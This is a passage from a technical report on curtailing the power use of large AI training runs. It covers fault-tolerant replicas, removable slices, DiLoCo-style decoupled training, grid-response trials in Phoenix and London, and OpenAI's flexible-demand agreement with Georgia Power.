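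Next, each server starts its programs, passes a health check and loads the checkpoint. This takes hardly any longer in a larger run. The first training step can then take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to compile code and fill its buffers with training text.

Altogether, a restart at this scale takes up to ten minutes. If the run fails every 18 minutes, it trains for only eight of them, so its effective training time is

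$$\frac{18-10}{18}=44\%.$$

This leaves out the work the run has to repeat. If it saved a checkpoint every four minutes, it would lose another two minutes per failure on average, and effective time would drop to 33 percent. But the result depends heavily on the failure rate, which is uncertain at this scale. Effective time would be 80 percent with a ten-minute restart and one interruption every 51 minutes, the rate implied by Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

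The timings are also rough, because Meta could run only a few experiments of this size and some stages vary a lot between attempts.

Much of the delay comes from doing these steps one after another. Zhao and colleagues point out that in ordinary software a GPU cannot load its part of the model until the network has given it a number. Their system lets loading and reconnecting overlap, which helped it recover in 29 seconds on 128 GPUs.

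After a planned stop, an operator who has kept the same machines reserved can skip the search for new ones. Even a full ten-minute restart adds only 6 percent to a three-hour curtailment. Restart time matters more if the operator wants to remove only some of the machines, because ordinary software then needs one restart to shrink the run and another to restore it. All the GPUs stop training for a total of 20 minutes, including those the operator meant to keep running.

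### How a replica leaves and comes back

Meta addresses this with fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism. In an earlier design, Meta split the weights and optimizer state across all of a run's GPUs with no second copy, so losing one GPU meant losing part of the model. The hybrid design keeps a complete copy in each of 10 to 20 replicas and splits it only among the GPUs within that replica. The run can therefore continue as long as one replica is intact.

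The replicas still have to combine their gradients at every step, so Salpekar and colleagues wrote an all-reduce whose membership can change. The server's CPU keeps the list of members, opens and closes connections, and handles errors, while the GPUs move the data. In tests with 2 to 16 members, this all-reduce was nearly as fast as NCCL.

Suppose a replica breaks down during the exchange for step 99. After 60 seconds without a response, the other replicas treat it as lost. By then, only some GPUs may have received the combined gradient. In each surviving replica, one GPU therefore checks whether all the others have finished. If they have, the replica updates its weights and goes on to step 100. If any have not, the whole replica discards its gradients and tries again.

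Two healthy replicas can end up on different steps, so each replica reports its step number to a shared service at the start of every step. Those with the highest number train, and any replica that is behind copies the current weights and optimizer state from them.

The broken replica returns in the same way once it has working machines. If the others are about to start step 100, it copies the state they reached after step 99. Weights change only at the end of a step, so it can copy them while the others compute. The copy travels through the servers' main memory and does not compete with training traffic on the GPUs' fast network.

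The returning replica has processed no text for step 100, so it contributes a gradient of zero. With 12 replicas, the all-reduce computes

$$g_1+g_2+\dots+g_{11}+0.$$

All 12 replicas receive this sum and apply the same update to the same weights, so their weights stay identical. The returning replica trains normally from step 101.

### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta tried this once at full size, with 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each, spread across four buildings. The model had several trillion parameters. As long as nothing failed, the run was as fast as one without the new software.

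When the engineers killed a replica, the other 11 stalled for about three minutes. Detecting the failure, rebuilding the all-reduce and repeating the step should have taken half as long. A bug added 45 seconds, and the software that smooths sudden changes in power added another 45 when it reacted to all the GPUs stopping at once. Salpekar and colleagues had fixed the bug and found a way around the power problem, but had not yet repeated the test. Bringing the replica back added another 100 seconds of delay, mostly because its first step was slow.

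They put the effective training time at 80 percent. In each 18-minute period, the run would train for eight minutes with all its replicas, stall for three and train for seven with 11 of the 12:

$$\frac{8+7\times\frac{11}{12}}{18}=80\%.$$

(The printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives 80 percent.)

The total expected after the fixes is roughly three minutes. The measured stalls add up to about four minutes and 40 seconds, which would give 72 percent. Either total would give a far better result than 44 percent. If failures came every 51 minutes instead of every 18, the improvement would be smaller, from 80 to 93 percent.

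### Training with a changing batch

While a replica is missing, each step covers less text. To test whether this harms the model, Salpekar and colleagues used 256 GPUs to train mixture-of-experts models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. They began removing replicas after the first 200 billion tokens. In the harshest case, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps.

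The training loss fluctuated more when replicas were missing, but it returned to the level of an undisturbed run. Scores on four test sets, including code and mathematics, showed no clear difference either. The comparison is between models trained on the same amount of text, which the disturbed runs took longer to process.

These absences are long for a curtailment. At 20 seconds a step, 4,000 steps take 22 hours, whereas a three-hour cut lasts 540 steps. The result is therefore more reassuring than a test of brief failures would be, although the models were about a thousandth the size of those in the full-scale test.

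Lowering the learning rate while replicas are missing smoothed out the fluctuations. A gradient computed from less text is noisier, and the noise grows with the inverse square root of the amount of text. The best rule in these tests multiplied the learning rate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{replicas present}}{\text{all replicas}}}.$$

With nine of 12 replicas, the learning rate would fall by 13 percent. Reducing it in proportion to the number of replicas, here by 25 percent, generally worked less well.

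The learning-rate schedule may also need changing for the rest of the run. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a planned number of steps. If many steps cover less text than planned, the rate reaches its minimum before the model has seen all its data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that avoided this problem. Its participants earned rewards for contributing machines over the internet. When fewer took part than expected, the developers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps midway through the run so that the schedule would last until the model had seen all the planned text.

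### Using removable replicas to shed load

Meta built its system to handle failures, and none of its published tests removed a replica to save power, so we can only infer how it would work for curtailment.

A planned removal should be less disruptive than a breakdown. The operator knows which replica will leave and when, so the other replicas don't need to wait 60 seconds to detect its absence. If the replica left between steps, the others wouldn't have to repeat a step. Most of the remaining stall would come from the replica's return.

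Removing whole replicas cuts power in coarse steps. Each of the 12 replicas is 8.3 percent of the run, or about 8 megawatts at the 7.8 kilowatts per server that researchers have measured for H100s in training. If a utility wants a 10 percent cut, removing one replica would cut too little and removing two would cut too much. The operator could remove one and cap the other 11 to reduce their power by about 2 percent.

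A 25 percent cut would require stopping three of the 12 replicas in Meta's test. The replicas shared four buildings, so if they were spread evenly, the operator could stop all three in one building and turn off most of its network and cooling as well. But three replicas draw about 24 megawatts, and a site that can change its load by only 20 megawatts per minute would have to stop them one at a time.

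Removing three replicas for three hours would slow the run by a quarter and stall it for a few minutes. To save as much power with a cap, the operator would have to cut GPU power by about 35 percent, which slows a typical dense model by about 28 percent. So the two methods slow the run by about the same amount for a cut of this size, provided that the operator switches the removed servers off completely. A power cap is better for smaller cuts, and it needs no special software.

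In Meta's system, each replica has its own share of the training text and resumes exactly where it stopped, so the run neither skips nor repeats any. If the same replicas were removed for three hours every day, they would fall an eighth behind and still have text left when the others finished. The operator could avoid this by removing different replicas each day or by redistributing the text.

Smaller replicas would allow finer cuts, but they need more memory per GPU. A model with three trillion weights takes up 42 terabytes at the usual 14 bytes per weight. Spread over 8,192 GPUs, that is 5 gigabytes per GPU. To shed load in steps of 1 percent, the operator would have to limit each replica to 1,024 GPUs, and each GPU would have to hold 41 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, which must also hold gradients and intermediate results.

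Salpekar and colleagues ease this problem by moving optimizer state to the server's main memory. A GPU needs about 60 milliseconds to fetch each gigabyte back. In the example, optimizer state makes up about 35 of the 41 gigabytes, so fetching it would take about two seconds per step, a tenth of a 20-second step. The run would lose that time on every step, all year, to allow finer cuts on a few days.

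### Google's removable slices

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Google production run that trained on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data centre. When hardware failed, the run continued without the affected "slice" of chips. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the run had waited for replacement machines. Throughput stayed at about 97 percent while the slice was out, which suggests that a slice was about 3 percent of the run.

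Those units are smaller than Meta's, and the evidence is stronger because it comes from a complete training run with several hardware interruptions an hour. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. About half of the remaining time, or two minutes an hour, went on removing and restoring slices. The other half went on rare cases in which the method failed and the run presumably needed a slower recovery.

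Google's software has an advantage here because a single program controls all the chips. That program can change the layout without having to coordinate a new list of members across thousands of separate processes.

The method still keeps every chip in step, so the whole run pauses whenever a slice leaves or returns. While a slice is missing, the run trains on less text per step, and Google has published no details of how it adjusts the learning rate. The 97 percent figure applies to the loss of one slice, but an operator who wanted a 25 percent cut would have to remove eight or nine.

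### Synchronising every few dozen steps

A more radical approach is to let the parts of a run train separately for a while. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, several groups of chips called learners each start with the same weights. Each trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps. The learners then compare their new weights $\theta_m$ with the common starting point and average the differences:

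$$\Delta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}}-\theta_m\right).$$

A second optimizer treats $\Delta$ as a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. All the learners then continue from the updated weights.

This greatly reduces traffic between learners, but in its original form it does not make them independent, because they all still wait for each other at every exchange. Skipping an exchange is risky. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) explains that the learners drift apart between exchanges and only a successful exchange brings them back together. The paper proposes mixing the weights of only some learners at a time, which tolerates communication failures better but never makes all the copies exactly equal.

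Rare synchronisation can also make the model worse. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reported a validation loss of 2.723 for ordinary training and 2.802 for DiLoCo with 100 exchanges over the whole run. DiLoCo's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, was therefore about 8 percent higher. An adaptive version did slightly better than DiLoCo, at 2.784, with only 73 exchanges.

DeepMind's newest version shows little or no loss of quality. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a five-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and did equally well on images. The results may differ partly because of how often the learners exchange weights. DeepMind divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one at every step, so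 no fragment goes longer than 24 steps without being synchronised. Benchmark averages are also less sensitive than validation loss.

In this version the learners never wait for each other. Each sends its fragments to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary CPUs. The syncer can compute an update once a single learner has responded, but it waits briefly for the others to catch up. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and none to those that are absent.

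That short extra wait mattered in a test with two generations of TPU, where some learners were naturally up to 18 percent slower than others. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the model averaged 54.4 percent on text, but 16 percent of the computing time was wasted. When it went ahead with the first to respond, no time was wasted, but the score fell to 51.4 percent. With the extra wait, the score was 55.3 percent, still with no wasted time.

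An operator could therefore slow down one learner without holding up the rest. If decoupled learners were at different sites, a site under strain could cap its chips' power while the others ran at full speed. DeepMind did not test power caps, but its experiment used chips of different speeds, which would affect the syncer in much the same way.

### How much independence gains

Douillard and colleagues simulated failures in very large runs to compare the methods. The table gives the share of chip time spent on useful work.

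| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, full stop at each failure | 72% | 27% |
| One run with removable slices | 88% | 58% |
| 8 independent learners | 98% | 88% |
| 16 independent learners | 99% | 93% |

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, there was about one interruption per GPU every nine and a half years. At that rate, a run would need about 1.4 million GPUs to fail as often as the simulated run does with 150,000. The first column is therefore the more realistic guide even for very large runs, and in that column the learners outperform removable slices by about 10 percentage points. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, compares 88 percent with 27 percent and omits the stronger alternative.

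The real training runs were much smaller. The largest trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners in four US regions, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody would attempt conventional training across a country without installing faster connections.

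Links of that speed would be too slow for a frontier model whose learners leave and return. A returning learner has to copy about three numbers per weight from another learner, and the others may have to wait if this takes more than 24 steps. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, the copy would be about 2.4 terabytes at two bytes per number, which would take over an hour at 5 gigabits per second. Finishing within 24 six-second steps would require about 135 gigabits per second.

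With this method, two runs on the same data also produce different models, because tiny differences in timing determine which learners contribute to an update. DeepMind records the order of events so that engineers can replay a run to find a fault. Quality fell slightly with 16 learners and in short training runs. After identical further training, the five-billion-parameter models trained this way did better than the conventional one in mathematics but worse on a test of general knowledge, 18.6 percent compared with 21.4.

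### Learners that come and go by day and night

In an experiment that was nearly the reverse of curtailment, DeepMind trained a two-billion-parameter model on four permanent learners and added others intermittently, to imitate chips that are free only at night. With four extra learners for half of the work, the run finished in 75 percent of the normal time. A conventional run with the same extra chips was no faster, because copying the model to new machines and exchanging gradients over long distances cancelled out the time saved. Benchmark scores showed no consistent change.

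If joining and leaving took no time, doing half the work at normal speed and half at double speed would take $0.5+0.25$ of the original time, which is exactly the 75 percent. The other cases match just as closely, so these times look calculated rather than measured. The experiment is better evidence that the model learns well under such a schedule than that real sites could follow one without delays.

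The run described by Lidin and colleagues is the largest example with real machines joining and leaving. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges of updates, which they compressed by a factor of more than 146. The model did better than K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size, on some tests and worse on others. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent and K2 scored 65.5 percent. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

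The organisers kept slightly more participants active than they needed, so that spares could replace any that dropped out. That works when individuals leave at random, but a regional power shortage would remove many at once. The run also used only about an eightieth as much computation as Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

### Following surplus wind and solar power

*Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (Wiesner, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a training run whose sites operate only when electricity is plentiful. "Curtailment" in the title means turning down wind and solar plants when they produce more than the grid can use. The idea is to use that surplus for training instead.

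The experiment used three sites with four A100 GPUs each. A site started soon after its region entered a surplus period and stopped once the surplus had been over for ten minutes. When only one site was active, it trained alone. When two were active, they trained separately in ten-minute rounds and then averaged their model weights, counting the site that had processed more text more heavily. If no region had a surplus, training paused.

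The model had 561 million parameters and trained on 12.8 billion tokens:

| | One site, continuous | Two sites, continuous | Sites following the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 17.8 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
| Final perplexity (lower is better) | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Energy, kilowatt-hours | 36.0 | 36.1 | 37.7 |

Stopping and starting did little harm to the model and raised energy use by 5 percent. The intermittent run emitted an estimated 1.38 kilograms of carbon dioxide, 5 to 12 percent of the 11.4 to 27.1 kilograms that a single site running continuously would have emitted, depending on the region.

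Wiesner and colleagues tested under favourable conditions, replaying grid data from January 2026 for regions with frequent surpluses. The machines were not necessarily in those regions. They also included Germany, which had no surplus during the test. They inferred surpluses from estimates of how much carbon dioxide an extra kilowatt-hour would cause, not from records of plants being turned down.

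Training Llama 3 405B, a frontier model, took nearly 900,000 times as much computation as training this small model. Even here, almost two minutes of each ten-minute round went to overhead, about one of them to packing and sending the weights. At the same speed, packing and sending the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model once would take 12 hours. A large run would need far faster links and the less frequent or compressed exchanges that the DiLoCo methods provide.

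Idle hardware is a more basic obstacle. Judging by the energy they used, the three sites were active for about 43 percent of the 14.6 hours. A developer who trained only on surplus power would need more than twice as many GPUs to finish in the same time, unless other work filled the gaps. The purchase price of recent AI racks, spread over five years, is about four times their electricity cost, so even free surplus power would not save enough to pay for the extra machines.

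## Field trials and supply contracts

Utilities have also tested curtailment on working clusters that run several jobs at once. The clusters in Phoenix and London met every target, but they had only 256 and 96 GPUs, respectively. OpenAI has since agreed to cuts tens of thousands of times larger at a campus it has not yet built.

### Phoenix: 256 GPUs and four classes of job

In 2025 Emerald AI tested its software on 32 servers, each with eight A100 GPUs, in an Oracle data centre. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The paper later appeared in *Nature Energy*. Most of its authors work for Emerald AI, and others work for NVIDIA, the utility SRP and EPRI, the US power industry's research institute.

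The cluster met the local utilities' requirements in two events, on 1 and 3 May. Each time, over 15 minutes, it cut its power to 25 percent below its average load. It then held the cut for three hours and ramped up again without exceeding its earlier load. In a third test, modelled on a Californian emergency of August 2020, it cut 15 percent and then another 10.

The jobs were pre-training of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries. Each job belonged to a class that limited how much average throughput it could lose over a period of three to six hours. The researchers put together four mixes of jobs:

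| Mix | Flex 0: no loss | Flex 1: up to 10% | Flex 2: up to 25% | Flex 3: up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 6 servers | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| 50% training, 50% inference | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 50% training, 50% inference, all flexible | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

All the pre-training jobs were in Flex 3, the most flexible class. In three of the mixes, all the inference was in Flex 0, so the software left it alone.

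The software could cap a job's GPUs, pause the job or restart it on fewer GPUs. On 1 May it used only pauses and restarts on fewer GPUs. On 3 May it used caps and pauses, and spread the slowdown over the jobs in proportion to their limits. Training jobs saved a checkpoint before they paused or changed size. Across the whole trial, caps alone gave the best average throughput, because the software could adjust them more finely than the other two controls. Pausing the most flexible jobs first affected the fewest jobs.

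Colangelo and colleagues report that no job exceeded its limit in 33 experiments with 212 jobs. Protected inference therefore lost no throughput, and pre-training lost at most half. These limits were generous, since, weighted by servers, they allowed the cluster to lose 25 to 38 percent of its throughput, depending on the mix, for a 25 percent power cut. Over a six-hour period, a Flex 3 job could stop for the whole three-hour cut and still comply. The trial is good evidence that the software can deliver a promised power reduction, but the lack of violations doesn't show that the jobs lost little throughput.

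Pre-training also lost more throughput than fine-tuning or inference did at moderate power caps, which fits the lower flexibility scores Emerald AI later measured for it on H200s.

The 25 percent cut was in the GPUs' own power readings. At their 400-watt rating, all 256 GPUs would draw about 102 kilowatts, so the cut was at most 26 kilowatts. A 25 percent cut in GPU power would be a smaller share of a whole server's power, about 18 percent for the H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues measured.

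### London: cuts without notice

The London trial measured more of the equipment and gave the software less time to prepare. It ran over five days in December 2025 at a new data centre owned by Nebius, a cloud company. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes a cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs that drew 130 kilowatts, a figure that includes processors, network and storage.

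National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, and EPRI sent the cluster 22 requests. These contained more than 200 power targets, because some specified a load that changed over time. In one test, the cluster had to offset the surge of nearly a gigawatt that followed a football match in 2021, when millions of viewers switched on their kettles. The partners report that the cluster met every target.

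In the fastest tests, the cluster received no warning. One test simulated the British power failure of 9 August 2019, when two power plants lost 1.38 gigawatts of output within seconds and automatic systems cut off about 1.1 million customers. The cluster reduced its power use by 30 percent in under 40 seconds. In another test, it took about a minute to cut its use by 40 percent, or roughly 52 kilowatts. In the longest test, it maintained a 10 percent cut for more than ten hours.

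As in Phoenix, the software capped some jobs and paused others. It also moved less urgent work to off-peak hours. In the ten-hour test, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal performance. That figure covers only the jobs the software was protecting, and the cut mainly slowed or delayed the others.

In Phoenix, the researchers had measured in advance how each job responded to a cap. In London, a scheduler picked jobs at random, and the software had to learn their behaviour as they ran. Some jobs started and finished several times an hour. The London trial is therefore the better test of a busy commercial cluster, but it resembles pre-training even less, because all its training jobs fine-tuned existing models.

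### One large run has no lower-priority jobs

Both trials show that a site with many jobs can protect some of them by slowing or pausing others. In Phoenix's second mix, 14 of the 32 servers ran protected inference. If all servers drew equal power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by about 44 percent to reduce the total by 25 percent. When one synchronous run fills a site, there are no other jobs to slow or pause. The Phoenix trial did not test this case, since its largest job used 64 GPUs, a quarter of the cluster.

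Power caps transfer best to a single training run. Emerald AI later found that cutting GPU power by 25 percent slowed the training of dense models by a median of about 20 percent. Under Phoenix's rules, a run that slowed by 20 percent for three hours and then trained normally for another three would just qualify for Flex 1, because its average loss would be 10 percent, the most that Flex 1 allows.

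Pausing carries over less well to a large pre-training run, because the run can only pause as a whole. The response times in London may not carry over either. If saving a checkpoint took 51 seconds, as it did at ByteDance, an operator who had to respond within 40 seconds would have to use caps or lose the work since the last save. Even with caps, ramp limits could slow a large campus's response.

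In another London test, the cluster adjusted its power every five minutes to follow the carbon intensity of Britain's electricity. A training run that needs ten minutes to restart couldn't pause and resume that quickly, so it could follow such a signal only by using power caps.

Neither trial tested a single training run on thousands of GPUs. Meta caps power at that scale, but not in response to requests from the grid. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* mentions two further trials of Emerald AI's software, in Virginia and Illinois, and a planned site in Virginia called Aurora. At nearly 100 megawatts, Aurora would be more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. The London partners expect cooling to be harder to coordinate there, since it has to follow the load of thousands of GPUs. According to S&P Global (2025), EPRI will test whether Aurora can reduce power while keeping critical training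 and inference going. To show whether a single large run can reduce its power, the tests would need one such run to use most of the site.

Developers can stop a whole run on purpose. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, for reasons unrelated to power. The pause lasted 11 days, as long as 88 three-hour curtailments. We can't infer from its length how much it cost or whether it saved any electricity, since the company could have given the GPUs other work.

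### The 1,000-megawatt agreement in Georgia

The largest pledge described here is for a campus that OpenAI plans to build in Effingham County, near Savannah. Georgia Power (2026) announced the 25-year agreement on 22 July. It covers about 3,200 megawatts, of which up to 1,000 are "flexible demand response". OpenAI later made the agreement the starting point for its Grid Protectors Program.

Georgia Power writes that it will be able to reduce the energy it delivers to the site at certain times, whereas OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a data centre that will lower its own consumption before a shortage affects residential customers. Neither company explains in its announcement whether the campus will slow training, stop other work or switch to batteries or generators. OpenAI adds in its post that much of the design and the operating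 model is still unsettled.

The London partners list five things a network planner needs to know about a flexible customer: how quickly it responds, how fast its load changes, how much it sheds, for how long, and how many times a year. Georgia Power's announcement gives only the maximum size of the cut. A thousand-megawatt cut would delay a training run only slightly if it lasted one hour a year, but noticeably if it lasted several hours on every hot afternoon.

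The full cut of 1,000 megawatts is 31 percent of the campus's planned load, which suggests that providing all of it with power caps would slow training considerably. GPUs account for about 57 percent of the power at Meta's 150-megawatt site. If OpenAI's campus were similar and one run filled it, the GPUs would have to reduce their power by about 55 percent, or somewhat less if cooling fell too. At cuts that deep, dense models in Emerald AI's tests lost about as much speed as they saved in power. If the run had removable replicas like Meta's, the operator could instead switch off four of 12.

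If the ramp limit of Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, applied to the campus, a full cut would take 50 minutes. The operator would need that much notice or a separate arrangement for emergencies.

Outsiders can't easily check the terms. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) reports that staff of the state's utility regulator approved the contract on 26 August, with added protections for other customers if OpenAI leaves early. *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, by Winckler for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a campaign group, points out that the elected commissioners didn't vote on it. NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* quotes a Sierra Club organiser who accuses the utility of trying to redact entire contracts.

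Georgia is not the only state with this kind of secrecy. *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) announced that Google had signed contracts with several US utilities for a total of one gigawatt of demand response. But public filings on Google's agreement in Indiana omit the size and length of the cuts, their starting date and the payment, according to E&E News' *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that data centres and utilities also lack common operating guidelines.

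The Georgia campus won't have a track record for some time, because Georgia Power will deliver its electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI has promised an annual public audit of its commitments by an independent firm, which could eventually show whether the campus cuts its load when asked. Georgia Power expects the agreement to let it build less new generation, so if the campus failed to cut its load during a shortage, the utility would have less spare capacity to make up the difference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that flexibility can't replace investment in new supply and transmission.

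OpenAI's willingness to accept any interruption is still a change for the industry. John McCarrick, the company's head of energy policy, told Geman that only about a year earlier a rival was defending 99.999 percent availability. That standard allows about five minutes of downtime a year, less than a very large run takes to restart.

### Cutting grid demand without touching the run

A site can draw less power from the grid without curtailing the training run if batteries or generators carry part of its load, or if the operator cuts other work. Data centres have been reluctant to do any of this. One explanation, quoted by S&P Global, is that cutting load or switching to backup power is "tricky and a little risky" for them.

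Batteries respond quickly and let the GPUs keep running at full speed, but they run out. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, which were promoting an alternative to batteries, say batteries usually last two to four hours and that longer or repeated use becomes expensive. Replacing 1,000 megawatts for three hours takes 3,000 megawatt-hours of storage. Prevalon, a battery supplier, expects installations at large data centres to provide 500 to 600 megawatts for two hours, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Is AI’s power problem becoming the US energy storage market’s golden opportunity?*. A 600-megawatt installation would hold 1,200 megawatt-hours, enough to supply 400 megawatts for three hours or 120 megawatts for ten. Recharging the battery afterwards adds to the site's demand.

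Prevalon also intends these batteries to follow the rise and fall of the computing load while on-site gas turbines run at a constant output. A battery that does this during a curtailment needs to keep some charge in reserve, so the operator can't count all its capacity towards the cut.

A much smaller battery could still let a run save its state after an abrupt loss of grid power, so that it wouldn't have to repeat the work since its last checkpoint. Two minutes is usually enough to write a checkpoint, and running Meta's 150-megawatt site for that long takes 5 megawatt-hours. Batteries can also power the site at the start of a planned cut while the operator slows the run or shuts it down gradually.

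Generators can run for as long as they have fuel, but it is difficult to get enough of them and permission to use them. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists obstacles to on-site power that include finance, permits, fuel supply, equipment, workers and the physics of running without a grid connection. Some companies are building it on a large scale anyway. Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* reports that Texas has approved 210 gas generators totaling 700 megawatts for a site in Shackelford County.

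But those generators wouldn't give the grid much extra help in a shortage. The developer intends 197 of them as the site's main supply and only 13 as backup. If all are the same size, the backup units total about 43 megawatts. A site that generates its own power all year keeps that load off the grid, but it has little grid demand left to cut when a utility asks for a reduction.

Backup generators can temporarily reduce a data center's draw from the grid, but the US Department of Energy (DOE) has treated them as a last resort. DOE's *Powering America's AI Future* describes how the department prepared to use them before Winter Storm Fern, and how several regional grid operators requested and received emergency orders. A data center operator who wanted to use them for routine cuts would need permits and fuel for the hours they would run, and enough generator capacity for the GPUs and their cooling.

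Cutting other work costs no extra equipment, but the site has to have enough of it. Suppose a run accounts for a share $s$ of a site's load and the utility wants a cut of $c$. To leave the run alone, the operator has to reduce everything else by

$$\frac{c}{1-s}.$$

If the run uses 60 percent of the load and the utility asks for a 25 percent cut, power to the other work has to fall by 62.5 percent. If the run uses 80 percent, stopping all the other work isn't enough, and the run's power also has to fall by about 6 percent. In Georgia, a run of up to 2,200 megawatts could stay at full power during a 1,000-megawatt cut, provided that everything else on the fully built campus could stop.

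Much of that other work may be inference for people waiting for an answer. The Phoenix trial protected real-time inference, and Colangelo and colleagues deferred moving it between sites to later research. A company with spare GPUs in another region could send the queries there, as the London partners suggest, if the extra delay were acceptable. Without spare capacity, the operator has to choose between slowing customers' answers and slowing training.
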